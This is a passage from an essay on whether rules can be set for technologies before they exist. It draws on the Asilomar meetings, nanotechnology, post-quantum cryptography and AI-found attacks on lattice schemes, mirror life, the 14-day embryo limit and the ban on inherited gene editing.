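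A guest list shows who had a chance to gain influence, but not whether they gained it. Blue and Hogan name no law that a government dropped or weakened because the principles existed. In 2023 the same institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which Blue and Hogan admit was badly at odds with the industry's pursuit of profit. An organisation that worked for the companies would be very unlikely to have asked for it. The claim might still be true of voluntary AI principles in general, but it needs evidence from legislatures.

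### Three hundred people and 27 entreaties

Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, helped organise the "Spirit of Asilomar" summit in February 2025, a fiftieth-anniversary meeting that tried to answer the critics. Campos acknowledged in his opening remarks that some people remember the 1975 meeting as a self-serving attempt by an elite to escape oversight, as Cernea Clark (2025) reports in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*.

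About 300 people came, twice as many as in 1975, and the mix was different. The organisers invited social scientists, policymakers, artists and members of Indigenous groups, and about a fifth of the participants were young researchers. Some came from China and the global South, which had no participants in 1975. Cobb, who took part, met both campaigners for modified crops and critics of them. The subjects included biological weapons, AI, microbes designed for release into the environment, and who should control biotechnology.

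With so many subjects, the organisers gave up on a joint statement. Small groups drafted nearly thirty documents, which participants revised online over the following three months. The organisers published the 27 that at least 10% of participants, or about thirty people, endorsed. They called these "entreaties" so that people could support one without agreeing with every word. Under the same rule in 1975, fifteen scientists could have issued a statement that the other 135 rejected. Two entreaties dealt with using genetic engineering in conservation, for instance to revive extinct animals. Both set out the opposing arguments and expressed hope that the two sides would work together.

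Several critics thought the summit had only enlarged the group of insiders. During the summit, 49 organisations and 41 individuals signed a statement calling it "a closed-door event of screened participants" (GMWatch, *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference*, 2025). GMWatch, a campaign site that signed the statement, says several scientists critical of biotechnology applied but did not get in. Stevens and Newman objected that participants could declare any working discussion off the record, and that the agenda again left out the genetic engineering of people.

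Naomi Kosmehl, of the campaign group Save Our Seeds, was admitted to the summit. In *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"* (Kosmehl, 2025) she reports that most participants worked in biotechnology and worried more about public trust than about safety. One group began to design a scale of safety levels for releasing organisms outdoors, and by the last day some participants wanted to drop "safety" from its name so that it would also reflect the benefits. Kosmehl opposes the industry, but some supporters of the summit shared part of her unease. One of the entreaties, *On Trust* (Kong, 2025), described the participants as "our own collective bubble".

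The most searching criticism is of the documents' form. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) uses a distinction from the philosophy of language between promising to do something and asking others to do it. The biologists of 1975 made a promise about their own experiments, which the NIH could turn into a rule for everyone it funded. People who endorsed documents that only asked others to act took on no obligation themselves, so a regulator has no commitment to enforce.

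Participants at the summit discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes. Its developers had left out the sequences of viruses that infect people, but within a month of its publication a user had put the virus data back and posted the new version online. Asking users not to do this would have little effect on someone who wanted to. Cobb is more hopeful about the entreaties. He sees them as beginnings and thinks the most detailed ones could give regulators a starting point.

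### The defence of a narrow agenda

Berg always maintained that the 1975 meeting succeeded because it kept to plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. The veterans who gathered in 2000 agreed, according to Capron. On this view, four days were enough to agree on safety cabinets and weakened bacteria but not on who should own life, and the broader agenda the critics ask for might have left the meeting with no rules. The 2025 summit seems to support this, since it had a broader agenda and produced requests instead of rules.

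The two meetings differed in too many other ways for the comparison to settle much. The biologists of 1975 had stopped their own experiments and badly wanted to start again, while nobody in 2025 was waiting for permission. The NIH was ready to adopt the 1975 result the next day. The field was also tiny then, as the biologist Michael Imperiale told NPR (Michigan Public, *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, 2025), and now the tools are cheap and widespread. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, gives the credit to a two-step strategy of containment, which suggests that the outcome depended on having a workable precaution to agree on.

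Agreement does not seem to require excluding ethics. The ethics board that proposed the fourteen-day limit on embryo research faced a moral question and still settled on a single number. It may be enough for a meeting to address one question, technical or not. If so, the organisers of the 1975 meeting could have held other meetings on patents or on releasing organisms, with different participants.

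The best test of the Asilomar organisers' motives is whether they would have welcomed other meetings on the questions they left out. If they narrowed the agenda to get a result, they had no reason to object to such meetings, but if they did it to protect the research, they would have resisted them. Historians could look for evidence in what the organisers wrote and said about the sixteen bills that Congress considered in 1977, and in the recordings of the 1975 debates, which archivists have recently released.

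To study the effect of the guest list, researchers can compare rules that experts wrote with rules that a broader group wrote for the same technology. If the critics are right, the broader group should restrict different things. In one small comparison, the residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, added little to the NIH's rules, which suggests that the biologists had not skewed them much in their own favour. But the city had asked the board about laboratory safety, the same question that the biologists had chosen. A fairer test would be a country where farmers and consumers helped to write the first rules for engineered crops. If the later conflict there was as bitter as elsewhere, inviting a broader group in 1975 would probably not have prevented the conflict.

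## Can a danger be described well enough in advance?

Critics of Asilomar say the scientists chose the wrong questions. People who favour waiting doubt that anyone could choose the right ones for an unfinished technology. Gene splicing is only weak evidence for this doubt when it concerns forecasts made decades ahead. The organisms that biologists feared in 1974 never appeared, but those biologists were worried about experiments they could already do.

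Three other cases are better evidence, because in each people wrote rules for something that did not exist. The first warnings about nanotechnology concerned self-copying machines that nobody has built, and a different hazard came to matter. Cryptographers have spent a decade replacing codes that only a future quantum computer could break. Since 2024, biologists have been trying to prevent mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things.

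### Nanotechnology and its two dangers

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines the size of large molecules that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. In his example, each machine takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, so the number of machines doubles 36 times in ten hours and one machine becomes about 69 billion. With enough raw material, the machines would outweigh the Earth within two days. People came to call this fear "grey goo".

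In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that researchers should give up work on self-copying machines altogether. At about the same time the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, published guidelines asking designers to make such machines depend on a fuel or part that does not occur in nature. Biologists had tried to confine *E. coli* in much the same way. Nobody has built such a machine, so the guidelines have never been broken.

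Nobody could examine the machines either, which made the danger hard to assess. In a published exchange with Drexler in 2003, Richard Smalley, a Nobel prizewinner in chemistry, argued that the machines were impossible because any "fingers" they used would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler replied that molecular machines can clearly work, since living cells already assemble proteins to a set of instructions. No experiment could settle the argument. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix wrote that nanotechnology factories would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves. The same year Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported finding no evidence that anyone would build such machines in the foreseeable future.

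Meanwhile governments funded research on nanotechnology's side effects, including the social research at Guston's centre. For 2006 US agencies reported about $38 million of research on health, safety and the environment, roughly 3% of federal spending on nanotechnology. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the 119 projects and found that 22 were not mainly about risk. Many of those aimed to use nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards.

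Loose particles and fibres that workers might breathe in became the main concern. In 2008 Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues injected carbon nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of mice. The lining there resembles the one around the lungs, where asbestos causes cancer. Long, straight nanotubes caused inflammation and lesions like those from long asbestos fibres, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2013 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended a limit of one microgram of nanotubes per cubic metre of workplace air. No wave of disease has been reported among nanotube workers, though asbestos cancers often take more than twenty years to appear.

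Some people had described this danger in advance. In 2002 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, called for a halt to the commercial use of new nanoparticles, partly because nobody had tested what they did in the body. The British report of 2004 pointed out that nanotubes resemble asbestos fibres. These warnings were extrapolated from a mechanism that toxicologists already understood, whereas the warnings about grey goo depended on a hypothetical machine. The record is therefore evidence against the grey goo forecast, the most famous one about nanotechnology, but not against forecasting in general.

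It was still hard to say what a rule should cover. In 2011 the European Commission defined a nanomaterial mainly by size, requiring at least half of its particles to measure between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in at least one dimension. The particles in many sunscreens meet that definition. Long and short nanotubes can both meet it too, although only the long ones behaved like asbestos in the mice. "Nanotechnology" is the name of a field and a budget, so a regulator can learn very little about harm from it.

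### Quantum codebreaking

In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved that a large enough quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. RSA, one of the most widely used codes, depends on the difficulty of that task. To read RSA messages, someone must know two large prime numbers whose product is public.

Shor turned factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. For example, when the powers of 7 (7, 49, 343 and so on) are divided by 15, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has a length of 4. The remainder halfway through the pattern is 4, and its neighbours, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. For a number with hundreds of digits, the neighbours usually share a factor with it, but an ordinary computer would take far too long to find the length of the pattern. A quantum computer could find it quickly.

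Researchers could work out what a quantum computer would do without building one, so it was unusually clear which codes were in danger. The machine would break RSA and, with a version of the same method, codes based on elliptic curves, but engineers could leave many other codes alone. The harm can also begin before the machine exists. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* gives the example of a thief who today copies encrypted passport images and facial scans, which victims can't change as they would a password, and reads them once a quantum computer is available.

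In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to propose replacements for the public-key cryptography that a future quantum computer could break. It accepted 69 proposals, published them, and encouraged people to attack them. Researchers broke several. In February 2022 Ward Beullens of IBM broke the smallest version of Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop. That July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium broke the smallest version of SIKE, another candidate, in about an hour on a single processor core, weeks after NIST had kept it in the competition.

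NIST published its first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse. Some companies adopted new schemes before the standards were final. The Hacker News (2024) reported in May that Zoom, the video-call company, was already using Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM.

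The hardest tests came from AI in 2026. On 28 July Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had attacked HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme NIST was considering for a later standard. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the model recovered the equivalent of two secret signing keys for a small test version of the scheme in a few hours on one server. A separate team using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 attacked the scheme by a different mathematical method. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody was relying on it yet, so the failure did no damage.

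On 30 November Anthropic published results that bear on the standards themselves, including a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These lattices have a regular structure that makes the codes efficient. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of independent cryptographers, explains why the attack matters in theory but not yet in practice.

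The strength of such a lattice depends on the size, n, and number of its building blocks. Cryptographers had expected the number of steps in an attack to grow roughly exponentially with n, so that doubling n would square it. With the new method and a fixed number of blocks, the number of steps grows roughly as n^(log₂ n), which equals 2^((log₂ n)²). If one ignores the constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the exponent of 2 only from 64 to 81.

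But the constants are enormous, and even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need much less computation than that and are still far from practical. The new method gains its advantage as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and get extra strength from extra blocks.

On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to switch to them faster. Anthropic was somewhat less reassuring, describing its attack as a limited signal that structured lattices might prove weak in future, though its other papers made it more confident in lattices without the extra structure (The Block, *A complete nothingburger*, 2026). The review panel expects someone to improve the attack soon.

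Shor's 1994 forecast was accurate but incomplete. It identified one means of attack, a quantum computer, and thirty-two years later AI models provided another. On 2 December US security agencies acknowledged that discoveries by AI companies also affect codes now in use, though they saw no immediate or widespread threat. The replacement programme can cope because its designers relied on more than one idea. SLH-DSA does not use lattices, so the attack does not affect it.

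The review panel wants more such variety. It also recommends systems in which engineers can quickly swap one code for another, which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) calls "crypto agility". This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep technology corrigible, and it has the drawback that Croy pointed out. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, many applications and devices come with their own cryptography, which organisations have to update separately. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and until the end of 2031 to change digital signatures. NIST now plans a faster timetable but has not announced its dates.

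### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things use only one form of most of them, left-handed for the building blocks of proteins and right-handed for DNA. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, which are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly, but there is no mirror organism, meaning one built from these opposite forms.

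Scientists first warned against making mirror life in 1992, according to BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, but funders went on supporting the work. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded three million dollars for a project to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells" (Asimov Press, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*). That year Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological risks, including mirror life (Ornes, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*).

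In December 2024 thirty-eight scientists, among them Esvelt and some recipients of the 2019 grant, published a joint warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), with a technical report of about 300 pages. They judged that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and should not be made unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Most of the scientists had begun as sceptics. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, everyone who had been trying to make mirror bacteria had stopped.

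Official bodies have followed at different speeds. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, whereas Britain's main research funder only added mirror life to its guidance on research that people might misuse (The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*). In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to define "red lines" long before anyone could make a mirror organism. The board's *Mirror Life* rates the risk from mirror molecules as low and that from a self-copying organism as extraordinarily high.

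The first rule with a penalty was the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. It bars federal money for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous, and a footnote puts the creation of mirror organisms in that category. Scientists who break the rule can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy does not forbid privately funded work, and a ban on that would take an act of Congress.

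Eleven days later the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which goes much further. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that governments cannot rely on watching the field and adapting, because there would be few reliable warning signs and containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. They want the United States to work openly with China and to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying. They treat defences as a limited fallback. If they are right, the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for AI would not work here.

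### How well the scientists understand the danger

Grey goo and mirror bacteria are both self-copying things with no natural enemies, but mirror bacteria would have a working model in ordinary bacteria. The laws of chemistry are the same for mirror-image molecules, so a mirror bacterium on its own should function just as the original does. How it would interact with everything else is an open question.

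Adamala and colleagues reason that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium or respond too weakly to stop it. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not digest it. The mirror bacterium could then spread like an invasive species and keep infecting people, animals and crops. Some laboratory evidence supports the argument about immunity, as immune cells have trouble cutting mirror proteins into the fragments that set off an antibody response.

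David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks this evidence is weak. He told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on both ordinary and mirror bacteria. He expects drug-resistant germs to be a greater threat than mirror bacteria. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, also considers much of the argument speculative, since nobody knows how a mirror organism would behave (Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*).

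Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety, however, examined the analysis independently in 2025 and supported its main findings (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*). The mechanism by which mirror bacteria would cause harm is less certain than Shor's theorem but far better understood than grey goo was. Perrin disputes how dangerous the bacteria would be, but he can cite measurements, which Smalley and Drexler did not have in their debate.

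### Where to draw the line

Almost everyone agrees about the two ends of the range, single mirror molecules and a living mirror bacterium. Single mirror molecules can't reproduce and have medical uses, while a living mirror bacterium would have few uses that chemists could not serve in other ways. Scientists disagree about the steps in between. Adamala and colleagues would prohibit both research that aims at a mirror bacterium and the production of a complete set of mirror genes or mirror proteins for a cell. They recommend no new limits on other mirror molecules.

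The hardest argument is about the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Some researchers want to use a mirror version to manufacture drugs. Others think building one would bring mirror life closer for little benefit. Sebastian Oehm, one of the thirty-eight, told BBC Science Focus that the line should not be drawn just short of the final bad outcome, because then even a small violation would put the world at risk. By that standard the American footnote draws the line too late, since it names only the organism. The policy does require independent review of research that might lead to a forbidden result, and reviewers could use this power to stop earlier steps.

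Other specialists worry more about forbidding too much. At a 2026 meeting of GESDA, a Geneva foundation that studies future science, its adviser Gérard Escher argued for narrow red lines instead of sweeping frameworks meant to anticipate every danger (*Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, GESDA, 2026). Evans, Callender and colleagues want a more nuanced public discussion about managing the technologies that come before mirror life (*Building Decision Points Into Research’s Slipperiest Slopes*, 2025). Two of them, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, also signed the 2024 warning, so some of the disagreement is within the group that raised the alarm.

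The line's position affects how likely a danger must be to justify an early rule. In the earlier worked example, a good early rule removed 60% of a harm of 100 and cost 3 whether or not the danger was real. Suppose that a late rule would achieve nothing, as Kalra and colleagues fear, and that the early rule has an even chance of being well aimed. The early rule is then worth having if the danger has more than a one-in-ten chance of being real. If the rule forbids only things that hardly anyone needs, its cost might be 0.1 instead of 3, and a chance of one in 300 would be enough. Moving the line back towards useful molecules makes the rule safer but raises its cost, which gives Perrin's doubts more weight.

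The scientists who know most about the intermediate steps also depend on them for their careers. For this reason, Cuéllar and colleagues, one of whom signed the 2024 warning, advise governments to consult ethicists, industry and civil society.

### What would show that the rule was aimed well

Cryptographers can test a replacement code by attacking it, and the NIH could test weakened bacteria by feeding them to mice. Nobody can test the fear about mirror bacteria so directly, because the decisive experiment would require making them, which the rule is meant to prevent. Researchers can still test parts of it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants for studies of how the immune system responds to mirror molecules and which antibiotics should work, on condition that nobody makes a mirror bacterium or anything close to one. Strong immune responses to large mirror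 molecules in many species would considerably weaken the case for the rule, while weak responses would support it.

Reassuring results might never be enough, though. The 2024 warning allows for a change of mind, and the statement that nearly a hundred people signed around the 2025 Asilomar summit would permit mirror life if research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risks. But neither specifies which results would be convincing. Studies of separate molecules can't prove that a whole organism would be harmless, so a moratorium with this condition could become a permanent ban without anyone deciding on one. The scientists could make the rule revisable in practice by agreeing now on which results would change their minds.

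Funding records could show whether the line is in the right place. Under a well-aimed rule, funders would refuse some proposals for intermediate steps while research on mirror drugs continued at its usual pace. If drug researchers gave up useful projects because of the rule, it would be too broad. If nobody ever proposed anything it forbids, there would be no sign that it restrained anyone. The 2019 project does show that some researchers wanted to make mirror cells, but the analysis persuaded them to drop that aim before any government prohibited it.

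The rule could describe mirror bacteria accurately and still fail if a laboratory outside its reach made one. Kalra and colleagues report that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, which casts doubt on the belief that everyone has stopped. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that a concerted effort would cost $500 million to $1 billion, so for now only a few governments and very rich funders could pay for one. Their published commitments and subsequent budgets are better evidence of whether work has stopped than the number of scientists who have signed a statement.

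## Do early rules hold once the technology works?

Nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium, so the promises of the scientists who gave up trying remain untested. Two older rules in biology have been tested, because researchers can now break them. One limits how long researchers may grow a human embryo in the laboratory, and the other forbids changes to an embryo's genes that the resulting child would pass on. Both were proposed more than thirty-five years before anyone could break them. As far as anyone knows, researchers have kept the first, but a Chinese scientist broke the second almost as soon as it was possible.

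### How day fourteen became the limit

The first baby conceived outside the body was born in England in 1978. The next year an ethics board at the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare held eleven hearings in nine cities, read more than two thousand documents from the public, and proposed that nobody should grow a human embryo for more than fourteen days after fertilisation. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984.

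Chan (2018), in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, gives the committee's two biological reasons for the rule. The first was the risk of pain. The nervous system starts to form at about day 17, and the committee subtracted a few days to be safe. The second was that an embryo no longer seems able to split into identical twins after a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, at about day 14. Before then, on this reasoning, there is no single individual to harm. The streak is also easy to see without disturbing the embryo, so researchers can tell when to stop.

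The committee declined to say whether an embryo is a person. Chan reads the 14-day limit as a compromise between groups that would never agree on that question. Warnock also had a practical reason for choosing a number, which was that "everyone can count up to 14" (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*).

After six years of public argument, Parliament put the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Researchers must stop at fourteen days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first, and going further is a crime. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, 2021) lists Canada, South Korea and Sweden among the other countries with the limit in law. Germany, Italy and several others banned research on human embryos altogether, and Israel regulated it without setting a time limit.

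While the limit was spreading, nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than a week. Matthews and colleagues point out that this made the compromise lopsided, because scientists who accepted the limit gave up nothing they could do, while opponents of all embryo research gave up their demand for a complete ban. Appleby and Bredenoord (2018), in *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, wrote that the rule had been "a shining example" of science policy for several decades, but it could have stopped researchers only in the last two of those years.

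The limit seems unlikely to have discouraged scientists from working on better ways to keep embryos alive. They were allowed to study the second week, which was scientifically interesting because an embryo normally implants in the womb at about day 7. Still, nobody reached day 12 until 2016, so the obstacle was probably technique.

### Two teams stop

In 2016 a team in Cambridge, England, and another at Rockefeller University in New York reported growing human embryos for twelve to thirteen days. The embryos attached to a dish and kept organising themselves without tissue from a mother. Both teams ended their experiments by day 14 and gave the 14-day limit as their reason.

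Continuing would have been a crime for the Cambridge scientists but not for the New York team. American law forbids federal funding of research that destroys embryos but sets no time limit on privately funded work, so the New York team stopped because of a norm. Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz, who headed the Cambridge laboratory, was one of the few people in the world able to go further, and she later argued against changing the limit without a more rigorous debate.

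Work on monkeys weakens the objection that the human embryos might have died within a day or two anyway. In 2019 two Chinese teams used similar methods to grow monkey embryos, which no fourteen-day rule protects, to day 20, well past the stage at which the streak appears. In the seven years since, no team has reported growing a human embryo past day 14, although human embryos are of much greater medical interest. In a 2026 briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, wrote that researchers now destroy embryos at day 14 because the law requires it, not because of any technical barrier.

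The gap between monkeys and humans is good evidence that an early rule restrained people who could have broken it. But the evidence comes from a few laboratories that depend on universities, journals and embryo donors, all of which would probably have punished a breach. We can infer little from it about a laboratory that needed none of them.

### Moving the line

In 2016, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, prohibited growing human embryos in the laboratory past fourteen days. In 2021, it took this off its list of forbidden experiments. Its new position, quoted in the fertility and genetics newsletter BioNews, is that a specialised review "could weigh whether the scientific objectives necessitate and justify" a longer time. The society wanted public support and permission under local law first.

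People who think interests decide whether rules hold would expect this. The scientists kept a strict rule for decades while it didn't hinder their work, and their own professional body relaxed it five years after it began to. The timing fits that explanation, but the society could change only its own guidelines, and existing national laws stayed the same.

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses clinics and embryo research, cannot extend the limit itself. In November 2024 it recommended that Parliament do so. BioNews reported the proposed limit as 28 days. A year earlier, 70 members of the public had spent more than 15 hours in workshops with scientists, ethicists and others, according to the Babraham Institute (2023), a research centre near Cambridge. Many were open to an extension. Spending that long with enthusiasts may have swayed them, so the result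 is better evidence of what informed citizens could accept than of what most people think.

The government has not acted. When asked about the HFEA's recommendation in July 2025, a health minister said that the department had "no current plans" to extend the limit (Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments*, 2025). The Nuffield Council meanwhile began its own review, which included a citizens' summit of more than 100 people. It promised a final report for the autumn of 2026 but had not published one by early December.

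They may be in no hurry. In a House of Lords debate that June, transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2026), Baroness Blake said for the government that there was no time to reform the Act in the current session. Parliament has updated it only once, in 2008. The limit has therefore survived in Britain since 2016 partly because the parliamentary timetable is crowded, as well as because people believe in it. Advocates of waiting complain that early rules are hard to change in this way, although here the difficulty protects a rule that many people value. Baroness Deech, who once chaired the HFEA, suggested letting ministers extend the limit by an order that Parliament approves, without a new Act.

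The Netherlands is a better test of conviction, because its legislators did find time to change their embryo law. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, where previously they could use only those left over from fertility treatment. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that the new law keeps the fourteen-day limit and still forbids inherited genetic changes. Its supporters mainly wanted to study the first hours and days after fertilisation, so the limit did not prevent the research they were asking for. But the country's Health Council had recommended 28 days in 2023, and the legislators kept the limit at fourteen even while changing the rule on creating embryos. Schelling's idea that people return to a prominent line would explain this, but so would ordinary caution in a chamber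 where two changed votes would have defeated the bill.

### Embryos with no first day

Scientists can also study development after day 14 without breaking the rule, by growing stem cells into clusters that imitate parts of an early embryo. No egg is fertilised, so there is no starting day for a fourteen-day count. Matthews and colleagues explain that a model can take less than fourteen days to imitate a stage that real embryos reach at about day 17, and can do so without ever forming a primitive streak.

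Warnock's committee chose a 14-day limit and the appearance of the primitive streak because both were easy to check, but neither works for embryo models. The German army exploited a similar gap in 1915 when it argued that its gas canisters were not projectiles. Biologists' motives are quite different, since many value the models as a way to use fewer embryos. According to the Nuffield Council's briefing, British research on the models falls outside the existing regulations, and scientists have followed a voluntary code since 2024. In Australia, lawyers read the law as treating such models much like embryos, which has effectively stopped the research.

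The council wants Parliament to declare the models legally distinct from embryos and to ban implanting them in a womb. That would fix one problem with the rule, but it would not settle what the limit was meant to protect, because Warnock's first reason for the limit would apply to a model that could feel pain even though her wording would not cover it.

### The rule against changing inherited genes

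The second rule dates from when the technology was even further from practical use. In 1982 the Council of Europe's assembly asserted a right to an unaltered genetic inheritance, and the Council's 1997 convention on biomedicine forbade any treatment intended to change the genes of a patient's descendants. Britain and Germany had their own laws. In 2003 China's health ministry prohibited fertility clinics from altering the genes of embryos. None of these rules constrained anyone until about 2013, when biologists adapted CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen point, for use in human cells.

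In April 2015 a team in Guangzhou published the first attempt to edit human embryos. They used 86 embryos that could never have become babies, and the editing succeeded in only a few. Scientists had already heard about the work, and in March two groups had responded. One, which included Paul Berg and David Baltimore from the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, urged researchers not to try such editing in patients. The other, which included the geneticist Fyodor Urnov, called for a halt even to laboratory work that altered the genes of sperm, eggs or embryos.

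That December the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington, which Baltimore chaired. Its organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to make a baby from an edited embryo "unless and until" researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society that the use was appropriate. They also asked for regular reviews. The same month, Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any application to do this.

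A little over two years later, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, implanted edited embryos in a patient. He wanted to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, and he recruited couples in which the man had the virus. Doctors could already prevent infection in such cases by washing the sperm, so the children had little to gain from the editing. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls, and a third child was born in 2019. According to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, scientists were so alarmed because CRISPR might have made dangerous mutations elsewhere in the girls' DNA, which they could pass on.

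Chan's article on the fourteen-day rule had appeared that July, when the mother of the twins was already pregnant. In it, Chan remarked that someone might soon announce a gene-edited baby after the fact, as a New York doctor had done in 2016 with another new technique. The same month, the Nuffield Council concluded that editing embryos could be acceptable in some circumstances but did not recommend an immediate change to British law, Williams reported in *Bioethics Council*, an article for The Scientist.

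He Jiankui appears to have known about the norm, because a Chinese court found that he had forged an ethics committee's approval. Several American scientists had heard something of his plans, and some told him not to go ahead, but none of them raised a public alarm. Everyone involved knew the rule, but nobody was responsible for enforcing it. China's 2003 prohibition carried no criminal penalty, so the court convicted him of practising medicine without a licence and sent him to prison for three years. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021.

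So a thirty-six-year-old norm did not stop the first person who was both able and determined to break it, though it may have stopped others. Within days of the announcement, a fertility clinic in Dubai wrote to He Jiankui asking for training in embryo editing. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, said he planned to implant edited embryos, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and he is not known to have done it. That year a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives dropped the FDA ban from a spending bill, and the full committee restored it. The scandal seems to have strengthened the rule, as Finnemore and Sikkink would expect of a norm that survives a challenge.

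### Companies that want the rule changed

The next challenge is better funded. Origin Genomics, in New York, and Preventive, in San Francisco, are developing ways to correct inherited diseases in embryos. Cathy Tie, who runs Origin, told NPR that her company tests its editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos. She hopes to collect enough data to persuade Congress to let the FDA consider trials. A Manhattan couple whose family carries a mutation that leads to bowel cancer have donated embryos to Origin and invested in the company.

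Safer tools help their case. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. In 2026 a team at Cambridge used it to switch off a gene called NANOG in human embryos, and found that without the gene, the cells that form the body never appeared. The Polish radio station RMF24 reports in *Odkryto gen kluczowy dla rozwoju ludzkiego embrionu* that the method greatly reduces the chromosome damage that CRISPR caused in earlier embryo experiments. The team destroyed its embryos after six and a half days at most, and implanting them would have been illegal in Britain.

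If base editing becomes reliable, the first of the two conditions from 2015 will weaken, and the rule will depend on the second, broad agreement, which nobody has defined. Most scientists still think it is too early to make babies this way. Urnov, who signed one of the 2015 appeals, told NPR he doubted the companies were honest about their aims and thought their real business was "improvement". Alta Charo, a lawyer who signed the other, fears patients will travel to countries with looser rules.

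Origin's attempt to change the ban counts in the ban's favour, because a company that thought it had no force would not spend money on persuading Congress. A less flattering explanation is that the United States is a rich market where Origin can't sell without approval. If Congress refuses and a clinic abroad offers to go ahead, Origin's choice would show which explanation is right.

### How much the quiet years prove

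Defenders of both rules often cite their age. But nobody could have broken either of them for most of that time.

| Rule | First proposed | Binding moment | Years before it | Years since, to 2026 | Known breaches since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen-day limit | 1979 | 2016 | 37 | 10 | None |
| Ban on inherited gene editing | 1982 | 2018 | 36 | 8 | One project, three children |

The two columns of years deserve different weight, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that, without a rule, each laboratory able and eager to grow embryos past day 14 would have a 10% chance of doing so in any year. With n such laboratories, the chance that none does so in t years would be 0.9^(n × t).

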